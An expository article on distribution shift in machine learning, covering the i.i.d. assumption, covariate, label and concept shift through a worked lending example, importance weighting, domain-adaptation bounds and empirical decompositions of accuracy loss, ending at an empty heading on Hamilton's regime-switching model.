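# Distribution shift: why predictors trained on past data fail when the environment changes, and how far learned features help

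## What a learned predictor assumes about its data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. Spam filters, credit scores, weather forecasts and medical image readers all rely on such models, and any of them can lose accuracy when the circumstances behind the training data change. Sometimes the change comes from outside, as with a pandemic or a new law, and sometimes the people whose behaviour the model predicts start to act differently, occasionally because of the model itself. The problem is an old one in statistics, but deep learning raises the further question of whether models lose less accuracy when a network extracts features from raw data than when people choose the features by hand.

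### Learning from past examples

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as a forecast, label or score. For a lender, x could be an applicant's income, debts and years at their current address, and the outcome y could be whether the applicant repaid the loan. The predictor's environment is whatever produces these pairs of inputs and outcomes, including the people and programs that act in it.

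People made predictions from past data long before computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 turned a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau into a table of how many people of each age were alive. From the table he could work out a person's odds of dying within the year and use them to price a life annuity, without using any physiology. The English crown was selling annuities at the time, but the Breslau table would give the right prices only if the English died at about the same ages as the people of Breslau.

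Modern training makes the procedure explicit. A loss function puts a number on each mistake: often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The thing to make small is the expected loss, or risk,

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

where the expectation runs over the joint distribution P(X, Y), meaning every combination of input and outcome, weighted by how often the environment produces it. Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute R(f). *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, locates the difficulty of learning exactly there. What people do have is n past cases, and they compute the average loss over those instead:

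R_train(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a family of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average loss on the training data. Nearly all ordinary training fits this description, including least-squares regression. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning, which learns from inputs with known outcomes, as ERM over sets of neural networks.

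A low average error on the training data proves little by itself. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the extreme example of a look-up table that stores every past input with its outcome and returns a constant for any other input. Its training error is zero, but it is useless on new inputs. Establishing when a low training error implies a low risk therefore requires an assumption about the data.

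### One distribution for past and future

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives the classic statement of what a learned predictor assumes about its data. It describes learning with three components: a generator that produces inputs independently from a distribution P(x), a "supervisor" that returns an outcome for each input according to P(y|x), and a learning machine that chooses among functions. Vapnik calls both distributions "fixed but unknown". Textbooks still use nearly the same phrase, such as "unknown, but fixed" in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

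Under that assumption Vapnik can bound the risk. For yes-or-no classification, with probability at least 1 − η, every function in the family satisfies

R(f) < R_train(f) + √{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n}.

Here h is the VC-dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is (the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way). The added term shrinks as n grows, so with enough cases a low training average implies a low risk. The bound holds for any P, but the risk on the left covers only further draws from the same P that produced the training cases.

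Statisticians abbreviate the assumption to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. *Identically distributed* means that every case, past or future, comes from the same P(X, Y). *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* illustrates this with a program that recognises car models from photographs. Photographs taken over a short period meet the condition, but photographs spanning the last few decades do not, because the cars on the road have changed. *Independent* means that one case carries no information about the next. A thousand photographs of the same ten cars are not independent, nor are a thousand consecutive days of weather, so either set provides less evidence than a thousand independent cases would. The textbook also treats biased collection, such as taking all the photographs near a Tesla dealership, as a failure of independence, though it is at least as much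 a failure of identical distribution. Independence rarely holds exactly in practice, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes in a footnote, but identical distribution matters more for distribution shift.

A predictor trained on old data can't be relied on for new data without some assumption about how the two are related. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier that was always right is now always wrong, and someone who sees only the new pictures, without labels, can't detect the change. Assuming that old and new data come from the same distribution rules out such cases. Weaker assumptions allow one part of P(X, Y) to change while another stays fixed, and the different kinds of shift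 are named after these assumptions.

The assumption is also under strain from the start because outcomes take time to become known. By the time a lender has the records to learn from, they describe applicants from some time ago. In his 2006 article *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand called the assumption fundamental to the classical approach and illustrated the strain with bank customers whose true classes became known only after two years.

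### Why a held-out test set does not help

Practitioners usually train on part of their records and measure the error on the rest, rather than relying on bounds like Vapnik's. According to Hardt and Recht, Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs may have been the first to split data this way. He used 1,800 handwritten characters that Bill Highleyman and a colleague had scanned at Bell Labs, training on the characters of 40 writers and testing on those of 10 others.

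The method catches memorisation very well. The look-up table fails it at once. It is also precise: with 10,000 held-out cases and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) puts the measured error within about 1.4 percentage points of the true risk, with 95 per cent probability. The trouble lies in which risk that is. Write R_old for the risk in the environment that produced the records and R_new for the risk where the predictor will work. Then, trivially,

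R_new(f) = R_train(f) + [R_old(f) − R_train(f)] + [R_new(f) − R_old(f)].

A held-out set can be used to estimate R_old, and therefore the first bracket, the generalisation gap. It contains no information about the second bracket, because every case in it comes from the old environment. A larger held-out set only makes the estimate of R_old more precise.

The American standards institute NIST collected handwritten digits for training from Census Bureau employees and digits for testing from high-school students. The MNIST benchmark was made by pooling and shuffling the two sets, then splitting them again. This gave a cleaner benchmark, but the new split no longer measured how well a predictor trained on the employees' handwriting reads the students'.

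A worthless predictor can score very well on a shuffled split. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get blood from patients but not from healthy men, so it used blood from university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease.

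Reusing the same records in cleverer ways does not solve this problem. In a *Comment* on Hand's article, one discussant warns that cross-validation (holding out each part of the data in turn) and bootstrapping (resampling the data at random) give overly optimistic estimates when the population drifts. A test set can also become unreliable for an unrelated reason, when people repeatedly tune their models against it, but a fresh sample from the same source fixes that.

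### Too few examples and the wrong examples

Small samples and unrepresentative samples both produce bad predictions, and people often recommend more data for either problem. A hypothetical survey shows how the two problems differ. Suppose that 60 per cent of households in the Northside district would use a new bus line, compared with 45 per cent in Southside. A pollster, not knowing either figure, surveys only Northside households and uses the result as the forecast for both districts. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of that forecast in percentage points.

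| Households surveyed in Northside | Error for Northside | Error for Southside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 15.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 15.0 |

The error for Northside is sampling error, which falls with the square root of the sample size, so surveying a hundred times as many households cuts it to a tenth. However many Northside households the pollster surveys, the error for Southside won't fall below 15 points, the true difference between the districts. Surveying a hundred households in Southside would reduce it to about 5 points, a smaller error than the hundred thousand from Northside would give. Splitting the Northside answers in half would reassure the pollster without revealing the Southside error, because the two halves of 5,000 would typically agree to within about a point, both near 60 per cent.

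If the two districts had been alike, the Northside survey would have worked for Southside too. Whether data are representative therefore depends on what they are used for. For example, car photographs from Italy may be suitable for training a predictor for use in Rome but not in Tokyo.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) traces several uses of "representative", including typicality, a miniature of the whole, and the absence of selective forces. Prediction needs a strict sense, in which data are representative if they come from the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes as the cases the predictor will face. This is hard to certify because, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. It is even harder for forecasts, because part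 of the population does not exist yet.

### Features, chosen and learned

Predictors usually work on features, which are quantities computed from the raw input, and for a long time people chose these features themselves. When John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart worked on Highleyman's characters at the Stanford Research Institute, they described each image by the outputs of 84 simple edge detectors, which covered different orientations and different regions of the image. Training then set only the weight of each of the 84 numbers. A credit analyst who divides debt by income before fitting a model is also choosing a feature.

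Automatic feature extraction leaves this step to training. A deep network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which computes

x_next = φ(A·x + b),

where x is the list of numbers from the layer below, A and b contain adjustable weights, and φ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. In a network for images, x starts as the brightness of each pixel. The first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The last layer takes the features that reach it, forms a weighted sum for each possible label, and the label with the largest sum is the output.

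Deep networks learn features such as edge detectors during training instead of relying on people to write them. Hardt and Recht explain that the defining step of deep learning is to optimise the weights of every layer. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. People still choose the number and type of layers, the loss and the data. But the same minimisation produces both the features and their final weighting, so a learned feature, like everything else in ERM, is there because it lowers the average loss on the training records.

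A predictor can use features learned from data outside its own task. Pretraining means training a network first on a large general dataset. Image networks have often been pretrained on the 2012 ImageNet competition set, while text networks learn to predict how a passage continues, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning means training the network further on a smaller dataset for the actual task, adjusting all or some of its weights. A pretrained predictor has therefore been trained on two distributions, and the general one can have its own peculiarities. For example, 118 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are dog breeds.

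Researchers who study distribution shift commonly measure two kinds of accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct outputs on held-out data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on data from a different distribution. If a researcher trained a model on the census clerks' digits, its accuracy on digits from held-out clerks would be in-distribution, and its accuracy on the students' digits would be out-of-distribution. For a fine-tuned model, "in-distribution" normally refers to the fine-tuning data. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* notes that the distinction is less clear for large language models, because their training text is so broad that it is hard to say which tasks fall outside it.

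### Where the study of the problem came from

Machine learning inherited both ERM and its neglect of changing populations from pattern recognition. Highleyman's 1961 dissertation proposed minimising the average error on a sample and contained the first formal study of train-test splits. Learning theory then concentrated on the gap between sample and population. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that their chapter on supervised learning, as is usual in the field, largely ignores populations that change or are hard to sample.

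Statisticians and economists had been working on those neglected cases under other names. Hand used the term population drift. Econometricians used the term sample selection for data that cover only part of a population, when that part differs from the rest. Wage data, for example, cover only people who have jobs. Hand's *Rejoinder* to his discussants mentions Heckman models, which economists use to correct for such selection, and Kalman filters, which can track a drifting quantity by updating an estimate with each new observation. He agreed that these tools existed, but asked how often anyone saw them built into the design of a classification rule.

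## The kinds of distribution shift and the error each causes

Machine-learning researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, which affects what data is needed to correct for them. A lender can correct for some shifts using only its old records and the new application forms, but for others it has to wait to see who defaults.

### The parts of the joint distribution

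There are two ways to write the joint distribution as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

The product P(X) × P(Y|X) suits cases where the input comes first, as when a loan applicant has a certain job and later repays or defaults. The product P(Y) × P(X|Y) suits cases where the outcome produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

Covariate shift means that P(X), the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates), changes while P(Y|X) does not. Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different prediction.

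Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in a 2000 paper, according to *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which covers credit-scoring models. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues brought the different kinds of shift together in their 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed common definitions in 2012 because researchers were using different names for the same thing, but the names still vary. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of methods for detecting change in data streams, uses "concept drift" as the general term and "real concept drift" for changes that require a new decision boundary.

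The categories overlap because a change in one factor usually changes the others. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates which of the four distributions change under each kind of shift. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), so by the definitions above it is a very restricted form of concept shift. Covariate shift changes P(X|Y) and may also change P(Y).

A change in P(X) can also be so large that new inputs fall outside the old support, the set of inputs that had non-zero probability. The old distribution doesn't define P(Y|X) at those inputs, so it makes little sense to ask whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same there.

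### One lender, three changes

Suppose a lender records one feature of each applicant, whether they are salaried or self-employed. In its records, 80 per cent of applicants are salaried, and 2 per cent of those defaulted. The other 20 per cent are self-employed, and 10 per cent of those defaulted. The overall default rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent. The lender's predictor predicts a 2 per cent chance of default for a salaried applicant and 10 per cent for a self-employed one. The table shows the effect of three changes, with all figures in per cent.

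| | Self-employed share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed | Overall default rate | Overall rate the predictor forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 20 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Covariate shift: the mix becomes even | 50 | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Concept shift: a lockdown hits the self-employed | 20 | 2 | 30 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Label shift: defaults double | 21.3 | 4.1 | 18.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

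When the mix of applicants becomes even, the lender loses more money on defaults, but the predictions are still correct for each group and therefore for the total. During the lockdown, the predictions are wrong for every self-employed applicant. If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 15 per cent, it will keep lending to self-employed people at a loss.

A predictor's error can rise even when its forecasts are still correct. With a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.034 on the old records. When the mix becomes even, this error rises to 0.055 because self-employed applicants are harder to predict, and no other predictor using the same feature could do better. In the lockdown the error rises to 0.066. A predictor with the correct figure of 30 per cent would still have an error of 0.058, so the outdated forecast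 accounts for only 0.008 of the increase.

In the table's label shift example, the number of defaulters doubles while the make-up of defaulters and of repayers stays the same. The default rate then rises for both the salaried and the self-employed, and the odds of default (defaults divided by repayments) rise by the same factor, 2.08, in both groups. Once the lender knows the new overall default rate, it can therefore correct every forecast with a single factor. A single factor can't correct for the lockdown, because the lockdown changes the default rate in only one group.

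### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses old records to estimate what the average loss would be with the new mix of inputs. It starts by giving each old record the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

When the lender's mix becomes even, each salaried applicant's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each self-employed applicant's record gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Suppose 1,000 old records cover 800 salaried applicants, of whom 16 defaulted, and 200 self-employed applicants, of whom 20 defaulted. After weighting, each group counts as 500 applicants, with 10 defaults among the salaried and 50 among the self-employed. The weighted default rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6 per cent, which is the correct rate for the new mix.

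The same calculation works for any loss:

R_new(f) = Σ P_new(x) P_new(y|x) loss(f(x), y)
= Σ w(x) P_old(x) P_new(y|x) loss(f(x), y)
= Σ w(x) P_old(x) P_old(y|x) loss(f(x), y),

where the sums run over all inputs and outcomes. The last line is the weighted average loss in the old environment, which the lender can estimate from its records. The second line is only arithmetic, provided that P_old(x) is not zero anywhere that P_new(x) is positive. The third line replaces P_new(y|x) with P_old(y|x), and that step is valid only if P(Y|X) has not changed.

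Weights matter in training when the predictor is too simple to be right for every input. The lender's predictor has a separate number for each group, so retraining it with weights would not change it. If it had to use one number for all applicants, ordinary training would set that number to 3.6 per cent and weighted training would set it to 6 per cent. Real predictors with many inputs fall between these two cases, and weighting makes them fit best where the new inputs are most common.

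Weighting does not help in the lockdown, because the mix of applicants is still 80 to 20 and so every weight is 1. The weighted records give a rate of 3.6 per cent, but the true rate is 7.6 per cent.

Reweighting fails when the old data contain no examples of a group that appears in the new population, a problem called missing support. If students begin to apply and the lender has no records of students, their weight would be their share of new applicants divided by zero. The lender cannot learn how often students default by reweighting its salaried and self-employed borrowers. The predictor may still return a number for a student, but that number depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. Having only a few records from a group makes the estimate unstable. If 1 old record in 1,000 came from a student and students now make up 10 per cent of applicants, that one record gets a weight of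 100, and the estimate swings by 10 percentage points depending on whether that student repaid. Even the mild weights in the 50/50 case reduce the effective sample size, given by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², from 1,000 records to about 640.

With many features, nobody can count applicants in every cell, so practitioners often estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input probability π of being new, that input's weight is π/(1 − π). A self-employed applicant in the 50/50 case has π = 500/700, so the weight is again 2.5.

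*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* describes a similar test for credit scorecards. Lenders often monitor a scorecard by its KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and repayers. When the statistic falls too far, the framework tests whether a change in the portfolio's composition explains the fall, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to decay of the model itself. That remainder is consistent with concept shift, but it can also include errors in the weights and the effects of missing support.

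### What new inputs reveal without outcomes

Defaults take time to show, so a lender at first has only the new application forms. During the lockdown the forms look the same as before, with 80 per cent of applicants salaried and 20 per cent self-employed. They contain information only about P(X) and are compatible with any P(Y|X). The swapped "cat" and "dog" labels in *Environment and Distribution Shift* were an extreme case of this. A lender that monitors only its inputs would get no alarm in the lockdown, but it would get one when the mix of applicants becomes even, although its forecasts are still right in that case.

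Unlabelled inputs can be informative if the lender assumes a particular kind of shift. Suppose that the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20 to 21.3 per cent. Under label shift, the lender can calculate the new default rate from this share. Self-employed people make up 55.6 per cent of its past defaulters and 18.7 per cent of its past repayers, so they would make up 21.3 per cent of all applicants if 7.2 per cent of applicants were future defaulters. Under covariate shift, the same rise implies a default rate of only 3.7 per cent. The lender can't tell from the application forms which figure is right, so it needs outside knowledge or some outcomes to choose between the two assumptions. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) makes the general point that nobody can estimate the best predictor for the new environment without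 labels from it, so methods that use only unlabelled inputs have to assume that the old and new labelling rules are related.

### How concept shift depends on the features

The lockdown did not have to turn self-employed borrowers into worse payers. It may have closed their businesses. Suppose that self-employed people with an open business default at a rate of 5 per cent and those with a closed business at 45 per cent, both before and during the lockdown. Before it, 12.5 per cent of the businesses were closed, which gives

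0.875 × 5 + 0.125 × 45 = 10 per cent.

During the lockdown 62.5 per cent are closed, which gives

0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 45 = 30 per cent.

These are the default rates in the table. If the lender records only whether applicants are self-employed, it faces a concept shift. Also recording whether the business is open turns this into a covariate shift. The default rates stay at 2 per cent for salaried applicants, 5 per cent for those with open businesses and 45 per cent for those with closed ones, while the groups' shares of applicants change from 80, 17.5 and 2.5 per cent to 80, 7.5 and 12.5 per cent. The predictor is therefore still right for each group without new outcome data, and importance weighting gives the correct overall default rate of 7.6 per cent.

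In general, if z is something that the predictor's features leave out, then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(z|X) × P(Y|X, z),

with the sum over the values of z. A change in P(z|X) looks like concept shift to anyone who does not record z, even when P(Y|X, z) is constant. A concept shift is thus partly a fact about the environment and partly a fact about the choice of features. This is the strongest reason to hope that better features reduce the damage from distribution shift, because a predictor with the right features could stay correct through a change that ruins a predictor without them.

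In the lender example, adding the closure feature helps only if closed businesses default at the same rate during the lockdown as before. If the government starts to pay their debts, the 45 per cent estimate is wrong too. The old records also have to contain enough closed businesses. Only 25 of the 1,000 records come from them, so the estimate has a standard error of about 10 points. If there had been none, adding the feature would have turned the concept shift into a problem of missing support. More detailed features tend to cause these problems because they divide the same records into smaller groups, some of them empty.

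### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result on how large the error in a new environment can be. It applies to yes-or-no classification with a family of rules, and it does not require P(Y|X) to stay fixed. For every rule f in the family,

R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + d/2 + λ.

The source error, R_old(f), is the error in the old environment.

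The divergence d measures how much the old and new inputs differ, using the rules in the family. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions across all pairs of rules. Estimating d requires no labels, and a practitioner can approximate it by training a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones. With m unlabelled inputs from each environment, an estimate of d/2 adds a sampling term of 4√{[2h·log(2m) + log(2/δ)] / m} to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here h is again the VC-dimension of the family.

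The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, which is the smallest value of R_old + R_new that any single rule in the family achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the family works well in both environments, so we can't expect training on old data to find a good rule for the new one.

To prove the bound, let f* be the best joint predictor. The new error of f is at most the new error of f* plus the share of new inputs on which f and f* disagree. That share differs by at most d/2 from the share of old inputs on which they disagree, and the old share is at most R_old(f) + R_old(f*). Since R_old(f*) + R_new(f*) = λ, adding these up gives R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + d/2 + λ.

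The lender can apply the bound to a rule that labels each applicant as "will repay" or "will default". No group has a default rate above 50 per cent, so the most accurate label for everyone is "will repay", and the error rate equals the default rate. When the mix becomes even, the source error is 3.6 per cent, d/2 is 30 per cent and λ is 3.6 + 6 = 9.6 per cent. The bound is 43.2 per cent, but the true error is only 6 per cent. In the lockdown, d is zero and λ is 3.6 + 7.6 = 11.2 per cent, so the bound is 14.8 per cent and the true error is 7.6 per cent. The bound is loose in both cases and is mainly useful as an account of what can go wrong. In the lockdown the entire change is in λ, which the lender can't calculate until it has new outcomes.

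Ben-David and colleagues also prove a cruder version of the bound, which replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new P(Y|X), and d/2 with a stricter measure of the difference in inputs. This version happens to be exact for the lockdown, giving 3.6 + 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.6 per cent. They expected the difference in P(Y|X) to be small in practice and concentrated on the difference in inputs. That was reasonable for their language examples, such as part-of-speech tagging, but is less safe for loans.

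The choice of features affects both d and λ in the bound. Features that make old and new inputs look alike reduce d, but they can increase λ by discarding information needed in the new environment. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by the same group (2006), had already called a good feature representation a crucial factor.

### Why no method works for every change

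No method works under every shift. Suppose a method receives the old records and a set of new inputs without labels, and produces a yes-or-no rule. Two possible new environments could have the same inputs but opposite outcomes. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same rule. If the rule has an error of 10 per cent in one environment, it has an error of 90 per cent in the other. Its average error over the two is always 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin, whichever features the method uses and however many old records it has. When the new environment has the same inputs as the old one but every outcome is reversed, λ is also at its worst, because the old and new errors of any rule add up to 100 per cent. This kind of change is concept shift, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls the hardest type of shift for any method that learns from examples.

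Ruling out concept shift is not enough to avoid this problem. Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál published impossibility theorems in 2010, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews. They considered learning from labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs under three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d and a small λ. Covariate shift and a small λ together do not suffice. If all the new applicants are students and no old ones were, then "students repay" and "students default" fit the old records equally well. A good joint predictor exists either way, but the records don't indicate which rule is right.

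Covariate shift and a small divergence together do not guarantee accurate predictions on new data either. Suppose all old applicants have an even age in years, all new ones have an odd age, and the family of predictors contains only rules with an age threshold. Such rules can barely distinguish the two groups, so the divergence is small. But people could still, in principle, repay at even ages and default at odd ones, in which case a rule learned from the old applicants would fail on the new ones. We can rule this out only by using knowledge from outside the data. A useful claim about a method therefore has to specify which changes it covers.

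### How measured losses of accuracy divide

How much of the accuracy that predictors lose in practice comes from changed inputs, and how much from a changed P(Y|X)? Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to measure this. Write r_old(x) and r_new(x) for the average loss at input x in each environment. The two can only be compared at inputs that occur in both, so the method constructs a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common to both environments, in proportion to

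P_old(x) P_new(x) / [P_old(x) + P_new(x)].

The change in average loss then has three parts:

R_new − R_old = [E_S(r_old) − E_old(r_old)] + E_S(r_new − r_old) + [E_new(r_new) − E_S(r_new)].

The first bracket is the loss from familiar but difficult inputs becoming more common. The middle term is the loss from concept shift, and the last bracket is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. A classifier that separates old inputs from new ones provides the weights for S. The method needs some labelled cases from the new environment, but far fewer than training a new predictor would.

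The division depends partly on convention. If the lender's mix becomes even at the same time as the lockdown, the default rate rises from 3.6 to 16 per cent. Concept shift explains 10 of those 12.4 points if the lender accounts for the mix first, but only 4 if it accounts for the lockdown first. Using the shared distribution gives 6.3 points. Such percentages are useful for comparing cases but don't measure causes exactly.

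Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 census data and on satellite images. For the census data, they used random forests (averages of many decision trees) to predict whether a person had a job. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | Familiar but harder inputs | Concept shift | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
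| People aged up to 25 only, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people aged up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The researchers built the West Virginia case to simulate a missing feature. Maryland has more educated people, and education affects employment, but the predictor had no data on it. Accuracy fell from 70 per cent in West Virginia to 61 per cent in Maryland. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 per cent, much as adding "open or closed" helps the lender.

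In the two cases about age, the researchers changed only the selection of people, and the method correctly found almost no concept shift. The remedies differed as the theory of importance weighting would suggest. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the researchers needed to add data on older people, which raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When the data contained too few older people, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent, a surprisingly large gain given that the whole drop had been about 7.5 points.

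Learned features can also create concept shift, as they did with the satellite images. The task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. Adversarial training (a method called DANN) pushes a network towards features whose distribution is the same for old and new images. It succeeded, and the loss from changed inputs fell from about 7.4 points to 1.7. But the relation between the features and the label now differed between old and new images, which caused a loss of 5.3 points, and the network was no more accurate on the new images than one with ordinary training. In terms of the bound, the method lowered d and raised λ.

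*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same decomposition on a larger scale, training 22 kinds of predictor in more than 86,000 configurations on five tabular datasets from the American census and traffic records. The table shows the paper's seven main examples. The drop is for the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows how closely accuracy in the old environment tracked accuracy in the new one across all the predictors, where 1 is a perfect straight line.

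| Old to new environment | Outcome to predict | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
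| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues attribute over half of the loss to concept shift in 87.2 per cent of the environment pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, although they give the figure as 80 per cent in their introduction. They report 169 such pairs, but they give the same number for all possible pairs in the seven settings, and 87.2 per cent of 169 is not a whole number, so the true base is probably smaller. The main finding doesn't depend on this detail. The R² column shows that where concept shift dominated, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which predictor would do best in the new environment.

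The study gives limited evidence about change over time, because nearly all the pairs compare places. The only comparison across years in the table has a small drop, mostly from changed inputs, and it covers seven fairly ordinary years in one state, which is a weak test of a sudden shock. A large share for concept shift also does not mean that a better predictor was available. In the lender's lockdown, the accuracy of the label "will repay" falls by 4 points, all from concept shift, yet "will repay" is still the best label for an applicant with a 30 per cent chance of default. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative regret, which compares the old predictor's error in the new environment with the lowest error that any predictor of the same type could reach there. The regret was small on several popular benchmarks that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest,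 for instance training on white men and testing on non-white women.

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is so common in tabular data because important features are missing. A census record has only a few columns, whereas an image or a text often contains most of what a person would need to label it. The researchers tested this idea on the California predictor, whose concept shift in Puerto Rico was concentrated among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education, where command of English might affect pay. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, while accuracy in California hardly changed. The same feature brought no significant improvement for a move from California to South Dakota, where the original drop was 9.9 points, so a feature that helps with one shift may not help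 with another. The researchers also chose this feature only after examining labelled data from Puerto Rico.

Later methods examine the source of a loss in more detail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates changed inputs from changed outcomes, then tests whether either has reduced performance much more in particular subgroups than on average. *ShapShift* (2026) reviews several methods that divide a change in performance among individual variables, some of which require a causal diagram of how the variables influence one another. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tries to supply the missing information automatically by converting each row of a census table into features from a language model, which can also take in background text about the place concerned. It tests this approach on 7,650 shifts between American states and territories.

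## Shocks and regime changes from outside

Changes differ in which part of P(X, Y) they alter, how fast they arrive and how long they last. Their speed and duration affect how soon anyone can notice them and whether the old records will be useful again. A pandemic, a flood or a new law changes the environment whether or not anyone uses a predictor, so such changes are simpler to analyse than those people make in response to a predictor.

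### Shock, regime change and gradual drift

A shock is a brief change that often pushes inputs or outcomes outside their recorded range, as when shoppers empty the shelves before a storm. Afterwards the old relation between inputs and outcomes returns, and the old records become useful again. A regime change is a lasting change in the mechanism that produces the outcomes. If a new bankruptcy law changes which borrowers default, records from before the law stay misleading. Gradual drift is a build-up of small changes, as when hairstyles in school portraits change so slowly that no single year looks like a break.

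These three terms describe how a change unfolds over time, so each can apply to a covariate, label or concept shift. They are much easier to apply in hindsight. The US Veterans Health Administration has a risk score that estimates how likely a patient is to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed more than five million patients a year. The share who were hospitalised or died was 3.8 per cent in early 2017 and 3.9 per cent in early 2018 and early 2019. It then fell to 3.1 per cent in early 2020 and 3.0 per cent in early 2021.

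The drop in the 2020 figure could be a shock, because patients stayed away from hospitals in March. It could also be a regime change, if care had moved permanently out of hospitals, or gradual drift, since a slow decline during 2019 would look like a sudden drop in annual figures. The pandemic alone probably doesn't explain it. The 90 days ended in March 2020, so even if admissions had stopped completely for the last two of the 13 weeks, the rate would have fallen by only about 15 per cent, but it fell by 20 per cent. The low rate a year later doesn't show which explanation is right, because the pandemic was still going on.

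### Hamilton's model of switching regimes

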